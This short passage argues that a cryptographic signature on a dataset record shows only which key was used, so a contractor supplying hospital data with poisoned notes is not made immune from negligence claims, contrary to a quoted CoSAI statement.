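However, a signature shows only which key was used, and a thief may have used that key. Even if the contractor did sign a record, the record doesn't show whether the contractor knew about the poisoned notes. If the contractor agreed to screen D for suspicious notes and its own signed record shows that it never did, the hospital can use that record against it. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".
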